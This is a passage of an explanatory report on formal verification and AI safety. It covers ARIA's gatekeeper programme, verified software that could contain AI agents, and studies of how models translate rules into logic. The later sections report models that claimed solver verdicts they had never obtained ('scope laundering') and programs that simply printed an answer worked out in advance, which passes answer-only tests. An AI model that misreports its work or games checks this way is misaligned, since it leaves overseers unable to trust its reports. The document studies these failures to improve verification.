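The original plan had three tracks. One would build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs, another would train AI to use those tools, and a third would apply them. Possible test domains included balancing the electricity grid, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine British teams had joined the applications track. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind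 a verified "gatekeeper", which would do for the AI what the monitor and backup do for the tank.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the training track. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He wrote that general models would probably soon have the skills the track was meant to develop, and that he had thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. ARIA moved the track's £18 million to the tools.

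ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of physical applications as well and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* concedes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. Physical systems remain a longer-term goal, using the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup as the tank example.

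The programme has funded much theoretical work. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams that are defining languages for world models and for certificates, which are proofs that a controller meets its specification in a given world model. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, modelled the processes mathematically, and is now building and testing tools with companies. ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. But as of early December 2026, its programme page reports no measured results from verification and no physical system operating with the kind of guarantee proposed in 2024.

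The change of direction makes success more likely, because software is much easier to model than a power grid or a patient. It also means the programme will do less to test the most disputed part of the proposal.

### People, biology and faulty gauges

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that nobody has anything like a complete set of formal rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions well enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says one group of proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

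Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 researchers, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay. He argued that engineers should design systems whose safety can be proved, and that the halting problem doesn't prevent this. He also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Another commenter also favours software that carries its own proofs, but found the proposals that Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

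Omohundro was right about theorem proving. But Dickson's objection concerns the premises of a proof, which a better prover doesn't supply. Engineers can design a machine for verification because they choose its parts, but they can't do the same for a human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. What the proof must cover depends on the specification. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof mainly concerns the machine and the software that compares each order with the list. Proving that the machine can't make anything that would make people ill would require biological knowledge that nobody has. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

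They propose treating human behaviour as in the tank example, with a world model that allows a range of actions and a proof that covers all of them. The tank's proof relies only on the limits on water use, 2 and 8 litres a minute, rather than on a model of people's psychology. Wider limits are safer to assume but make the guarantee harder to prove. If people could use 12 litres a minute, a pump that delivers 10 couldn't keep the tank above 20 litres, so no proof would exist.

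Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need to predict the world well to carry out dangerous plans reliably. At most, this shows that a neural network could contain such a model. They accept that people might not be able to interpret an accurate model of human behaviour, in which case nobody could audit it. Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so an engineer can read the figure of 8 litres and dispute it.

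An explicit assumption can still be false, so the proposal suggests including that possibility in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least `(1 − ε)^n`. For the tank, if ε is one in a million each minute, the probability of staying safe for a year is at least about 59%. The true probability could be much higher, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a breach. Someone has to estimate ε separately, because the proof doesn't provide it.

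The world model also includes measurements. Suppose the gauge shows 25 litres when the tank holds 21, and the AI orders 3. The monitor calculates that the level can't fall below 20 and accepts the order, but the level could fall to 16. An engineer could add a gauge error of up to 2 litres to the world model and give the monitor a 2-litre margin. The proof would still work, but it would now depend on the gauge never being off by more than 2 litres.

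Attackers can also exploit what a world model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They propose sensors and chips that reveal tampering, and monitors that switch to a backup when the world stops matching the model.

### Specifying harm

Limits on a water level are easy to write down, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is not. Whether advice proves harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could measure something that usually accompanies harm, but a capable AI might find ways to keep that measurement low while still doing harm.

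Dalrymple and colleagues raise these problems themselves. One of their answers is to specify the behaviour of a whole system instead of each part. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without defining what it means for the car's camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly. Another answer is to use conditions stricter than safety requires. These approaches suit machines with narrow tasks, but they don't define harmful advice.

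In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. One result is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, so this result alone doesn't rule out useful verification.

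Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The 2024 definition calls for public deliberation about this, and Ammann's plan includes research on how the people affected could take part.

### Verified software around the model

Engineers today verify mostly ordinary software, some of which surrounds AI models. The world model for a proof about such software can be as small as a description of a processor and the possible inputs. One success is seL4, the core of an operating system. Experts spent years proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of code meet their specification for every input, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe in *The proof is in the spec*. Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

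AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the system turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

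In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Kiran Gopinathan, who reported the Lean kernel bug, describes using a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a verified compression library written in Lean. In 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs.

| Software | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The code meets its specification for every input | Whether the specification is what users need |
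| 123 libraries | No failures on inputs of up to 64 megabytes, in code compiled for RISC-V processors | Whether the results are correct, and the versions compiled for most phones and laptops |
| lean-zip | Compressing and then decompressing data under 1 gigabyte restores it exactly | Files that another program compressed, and the software that runs Lean |

None of these proofs is about a language model's behaviour, but they can still help to contain a model, since an agent can't use memory errors to escape if the software is proven to have none. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Even a flawless email program will send a fraudulent message if an agent with permission to use it writes one.

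### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

In September 2026, reports circulated that a model had fixed 16 bugs in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, by formalising its code. The reports came from a post on X by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for modelling systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes), which fixed bugs including race conditions, errors that depend on which of two operations finishes first.

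Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs are real. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports similar results from an almost fully automated system, which proved over 1,200 theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

Finding bugs is easier than proving that none remain. If a formal model reveals a possible bug and an engineer reproduces it in the actual program, the model's accuracy no longer matters. Proving that the program has no bugs of a certain kind requires a model that includes everything the program can do. If Claude left the code that handles a lost connection out of the model, Lean could correctly prove that the model never gets stuck, even though the real toolkit still could.

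Tolmach and Klaus describe such a mismatch in an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers. The servers have to elect a leader. The model kept every vote it received, whereas the real program replaces a server's old vote with its new one. A proof about the model's elections wouldn't necessarily apply to the real ones.

The property can be wrong as well. An engineer might want to prove that items leave a queue shared by several processes in the order they arrived, or that no process waits forever, and proving one doesn't establish the other. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. As in mathematics, bugs in the checker and misleading formal statements can also undermine a proof.

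Engineers can make sure a proof applies to the program that runs, and not only to a model of it, by verifying the compiled code directly, as Anthropic did with the libraries, or by translating the code with a program that has been proved correct. An easier method is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. AI Engineer (2026) reports that AWS does this for Cedar, with about 100 million random tests every night. The tests can reveal a difference between Cedar's Lean model and the code customers use, but they don't prove that the two always agree.

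## How reliably models translate language into logic

Most of the systems in the earlier sections depend on translating English into logic, either a whole policy or the facts in a single case. AWS checks Cedar's code by running it on test inputs, but nobody can run an English sentence that way, so these translations need other checks.

### Five translation errors

Suppose an airline has the rule "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, unless the airline cancelled the flight". A correct formal version is:

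`if refund > 500 and not cancelled then approved`

A model can get this wrong in several ways:

| Error | Faulty version | Effect | Can a solver detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | `if refund > and not cancelled then approved` | The rule can't run | Yes, it returns an error |
| Wrong variable | `if fare > 500 and not cancelled then approved` | A $50 refund on an $800 ticket needs approval | Only if the variable has the wrong type, such as a date, or the rule contradicts another |
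| Missing exception | `if refund > 500 then approved` | A $600 refund for a cancelled flight needs approval | Only if the rule contradicts another |
| Wrong scope | `if not (refund > 500 and cancelled) then approved` | A $20 refund needs approval | Only if the rule contradicts another |
| True but empty | `if refund > 500 and refund < 500 then approved` | Nothing ever needs approval | Yes, if someone asks whether the condition can ever hold |

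The solver receives only the formulas, not the English sentence, so it can find only faults that show in the formulas themselves. Those faults seem to be the less common ones. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, had models write programs for scheduling problems and logic puzzles. Syntax errors were rare, and most disappeared once the model received the error message. The researchers checked 80 examples by hand and found that most errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints. For instance, one program had 9:16 where the problem had 9:18, which the solver could not detect because it accepts either number.

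Models also add rules that the text doesn't contain. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract clause that requires each party to return materials on request. When translating it, the model added axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the contract. If such additions are consistent with everything else, the solver uses them like any other rule.

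Empty rules are an old problem in chip design, where engineers prove that a circuit obeys certain properties. Qayyum, Ul Ain and colleagues warn in *Towards Reliable LLM-Assisted Verification Artifact Generation in EDA* that a property can pass because its trigger never occurs, or because the engineers' assumptions exclude the interesting cases. The airline could have the same problem if its refund form rejects any amount above $500, because then even the correct rule never applies. A solver can detect this only if someone has included the form's limit in its input.

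### Translating back and comparing

One way to look for the other errors is to translate the formula back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate this idea in four steps:

1. A language model translates a rule into logic, using a fixed vocabulary.
2. In a separate call, the model sees only the formula and describes it in English.
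3. In another separate call, it translates that description into logic.
4. The Z3 solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

When a rule fails, a model reads both English texts and both formulas and decides which of the three translations went wrong first. The system repairs that translation, redoes the later ones and compares again, up to three times.

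The researchers tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The figures are the percentage of rules that passed:

| Rules | Translating model | No repair | Starting again from the rule | Repair, same model diagnoses | Repair, Claude diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | Same as previous column |
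| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 | Same as previous column |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

GPT-5.2 was poor at identifying which translation was faulty because it chose the first one in 83% of traffic cases and 97% of wildlife cases. Its prompt included an instruction to check the translations in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, it chose the first translation far less often.

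A rule can pass this check even if the first translation is wrong. Suppose the model leaves out the exception for cancelled flights in step 1. If step 2 correctly describes the formula as "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval", and step 3 correctly turns that description back into the same formula, the rule passes. When steps 2 and 3 are both correct, the formulas always match, however bad the first one is, so a mismatch means that step 2 or step 3 went wrong. The result can still be informative, because a rule that the model mistranslates in step 3 was probably also hard for it to translate in step 1.

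Repair has the same weakness. Claude attributed 55% of the traffic mismatches to step 3 and only 25% to step 1. Repairing step 3 changes the comparison formula but not the original. Much of the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% probably came from removing false alarms, which saves reviewers time but doesn't improve the rules a company would use.

Amrollahi and colleagues also checked against the statute itself, using a small language model to compare each original rule with the description from step 2. After repair, the model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that had failed as for rules that had passed. About 16% of the rules that passed were still classified this way, though the researchers warn that the small model is unreliable on legal text.

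A member of the team also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful to the statute, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor errors. The sample is too small to settle much, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The paper calls agreement "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful translation, but the eight faithful formulas that failed suggest that it isn't necessary.

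Twenty-six of the rules stayed wrong under every repair method. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on another variable. Step 2 also sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, and step 3 then encoded the opposite of what the statute meant.

### When translations agree on the same mistake

Translating the original text several times, as Amazon's tool does with each chatbot answer, avoids the roundtrip's blind spot because every translation starts from the source. The method works well against random errors, but if a rule's exception is 40 pages away in a passage none of the models received, every translation will miss it.

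*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often a model makes the same mistake in its reasoning and in the program it then writes for a solver. In 84 cases, a model reached a wrong answer by reasoning in words and then wrote a program that computed the answer afresh. The program gave the correct answer in about a third of these cases, but in 37 of the 84 it gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning. In those 37 cases, the model had probably misread the problem and encoded the same misreading in the program.

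Test cases can expose a mistake that several translations share. For the airline's rule, four are enough to catch every error in the table that still lets the rule run:

| Refund without a manager's approval | Correct result | Error that gives the opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 on an $800 ticket, flight not cancelled | Allowed | Wrong variable, wrong scope |
| $600, flight cancelled | Allowed | Missing exception |
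| $20 on a $100 ticket, flight not cancelled | Allowed | Wrong scope |
| $600, flight not cancelled | Refused | True but empty |

A solver can generate cases like these, including ones where two candidate formulas give different results, but it can't supply the column of correct results. If the model that overlooked the exception fills in that column, it may mark the second case as "refused", and the incorrect formula will pass the test.

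People can fill in the column instead, but they don't always agree. In a study by Wang and colleagues, two annotators judged whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements, and they agreed on 81% of the examples. One clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". By strict logic, it doesn't follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose of the disclosure. Many readers would still say it follows. A reviewer has to decide whether to assume that the agreement states the purpose, and a formula reveals that assumption only to someone who looks for it.

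### interwhen's generated checks

A company could also have a model write the checking programs and see whether an agent performs better with them. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which turned policy documents into short programs. While an agent works, interwhen extracts the relevant facts from the agent's reasoning and tool calls and runs the checks. If the agent breaks a rule, it receives a message about the violation and tries again. Calls that change records must wait until the checks finish.

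The main test used 114 customer service tasks for a telecoms company, with Qwen3-30B as the agent:

| Checks | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| From the policy document | 42.1% |
| Also from failures in earlier runs | 71.1% |
| Also from each user's request | 87.7% |

The policy document accounts for only about 10 of the 55 points gained. The largest gain came from rules the researchers added after studying where agents failed. For example, the document allowed data top-ups of at most 2 gigabytes, but the tasks required exactly 2. Even a perfect translation of the document would have missed this requirement, because the document didn't include it. The last set of checks tests whether the agent finished the job, meaning that it made all the tool calls the user's request seems to need.

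Extracting the facts caused few problems. In a set of maze puzzles, 5 of about 12,000 extracted facts were wrong and 15 were missing. The researchers found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which a program reads directly, or in 398 values that a small model took from users' messages. Those values, such as phone numbers and countries, are much easier to identify than the facts TRAC's labellers had to judge.

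In another version, the model wrote a specification in Lean, a checking program, and a proof that the program matches the specification. This version scored 83.8%. It needs less human review because people have to compare only the specification with the policy.

### Answering directly or translating for a solver

Current models reason much better than those in early systems such as Logic-LM, so a solver may no longer make their answers more accurate. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5, on three kinds of scheduling problem and a logic puzzle, comparing translating the problem for a solver with answering it directly. Translating did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task according to the paper's abstract, or 16 according to its main text. For the four models trained to reason at length, it did worse in 12 of 16 combinations.

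The models also did worse on harder problems when translating, even though in theory they only had to state each constraint once and the solver did the search. When they wrote Python programs, their success rate on the most constrained problems was usually less than half their rate on the least constrained. Each extra constraint is another chance to make an error, such as writing 9:16 for 9:18. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) also reports that the expected advantage of translating large problems doesn't always appear in planning.

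Wang and colleagues compared three methods on their contract examples. A model answered directly, translated the text for Z3, or saw the translation and reported what a solver would conclude:

| Model | Direct answer | Model acts as the solver | Z3 | Translations unusable by Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
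| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Only Claude did better with Z3 than when answering directly. That result needs some caution because the paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with Z3 adds up to 12%, while an accuracy of 74.5% implies an error rate of 25.5%.

The middle method was the most accurate for three of the five models, but it is risky for an auditor. The prompt told the models to run the solver, but they often reported a verdict without doing so. When Wang and colleagues ran Z3 themselves, its verdict often differed from the reported one. They call this "scope laundering" and found it in 15.3% of GPT-OSS's answers and 52.5% of Qwen's. The reported verdict may be right, but no proof supports it. A company that wants a solver's guarantee should have its own software run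 the solver and store the result.

Other tests favour solvers. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that a solver helps when a problem needs little unstated knowledge but a large search. With one example program to imitate, CodeLlama-13B, a small, older model, beat GPT-4o on difficult puzzles about who lives in which house. But GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before answering, and the newer models in Amonkar and Kayan's test mostly did better on such puzzles without a solver. The tax cases are stronger evidence, because GPT-5's mistakes cost far less when it translated only the facts and a program applied rules that experts had already coded.

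This difference suggests that translation is more useful when the same rules apply to many cases. In the scheduling and contract tests, the model had to formalize everything again for each problem. A tax authority or an airline can formalize its rules once, have people check them, and leave the model to translate only a few facts per case. The need for checks also shrinks as models improve, at least on some tasks. On a set of travel bookings, interwhen raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 17.0% to 23.0%, but raised the stronger GPT-5.4's only from 55.0% to 57.7%.

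### Programs that only print an answer

Even when software runs the program, the model may have already worked out the answer itself. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for puzzles, schedules and plans. Although the prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, in 85% of the attempts they at least partly solved the problem in their reasoning first. This solving took up 24% of all the reasoning text.

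Usually the program then worked out the answer again, so the only harm was wasted computation. But 9% of the programs that ran took something from the answer in the reasoning, and 47 programs just printed that answer. For example, a program that should search for a time when three people can meet might contain only the line `print("Tuesday 10:00")`. If that time works, the program passes any test that checks only whether the answer is correct, even though no solver has checked the constraints.

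Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by about a quarter. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. A model can't work out the meeting time in advance if it hasn't seen the three people's calendars.

### Small models and redefined rules

Exact programs have the clearest advantage when the language model is weak and the text has a regular format. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, ran a 3.8-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. A router sends arithmetic, algebra and simple logic questions to exact solvers, and only word problems to the model.

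To recognise the type, the router reduces a question to a short sequence of word classes. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, then accepts or rejects the sequence. An algorithm learned these automata from examples, with the language model answering some of its queries.

The system's accuracy on 100 test questions was 98.3%. The best of the other methods, in which the model writes a Python program for each question, reached 72.0%. Accuracy was 58.7% when the model could choose among the same solvers, so not letting the model choose accounted for much of the benefit.

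Three-quarters of the questions were of types that suit the solvers, and judging by the scores, the system appears to have got all of these right. A workload with more word problems would benefit less. The router's 8.8-fold speed advantage over writing Python was measured in a different setting, which limits the model to 30 tokens per word problem and lowers the overall score to 78.0%. The questions came from three datasets with recognisable formats, and the team's earlier hand-written patterns had also sorted them perfectly. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the router would handle a logic problem hidden in a customer's email.

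Exact programs should also have an advantage when rules give familiar words or symbols an unusual meaning. Researchers at CosmicAI, a US institute for AI in astronomy, tested 11 models in *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*. The models had to predict what small programs would do after the researchers swapped the meanings of "+" and "−", or replaced the usual operators with letters from a rarely used ancient script. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all the tasks, and even it failed when the programs had nested loops and other complex structures.

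An ordinary interpreter would follow the new definitions. Policies redefine words too. An airline might count anyone under 12 as a child, or exclude grandparents from "immediate family". A model that answers directly may use the everyday meaning instead, whereas a solver applies the policy's definition once someone has encoded it. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and current models may do much better.

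### Withholding errors and correcting them

Companies often stack several checks, for example by having models vote on an answer or revise their own work. Accuracy and yield are useful measures of the result. Accuracy here normally means precision, the share of released records that are correct, while yield is the share of all records that the system releases. Suppose a model extracts 100 records from documents and gets 80 right. A check then withholds 25 records, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 75 records released, 70 are correct, so accuracy rises from 80% to 93%. But the yield is 75%, and the company has ten fewer correct records than before.

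InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, reports a benchmark of six reliability layers for language models. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but didn't correct them. Deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, did better than paid models. The article recommends looking values up instead of generating them wherever possible, and improving the first extraction before adding more checks.

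Amazon's low recall fits this pattern, since its tool is trustworthy mostly because it withholds answers. But checks can lead to corrections when they give the model new information. In interwhen's maze puzzles, the average probability that the model assigned to the correct answer rose from 0.40 to 0.88 after the first message about a broken rule. That message came from a program that had access to the maze, whereas a model that votes among its own answers or rereads them relies only on its earlier reading. If the first extraction missed the sentence about cancelled flights, a later check can restore the exception only by rereading the policy document.
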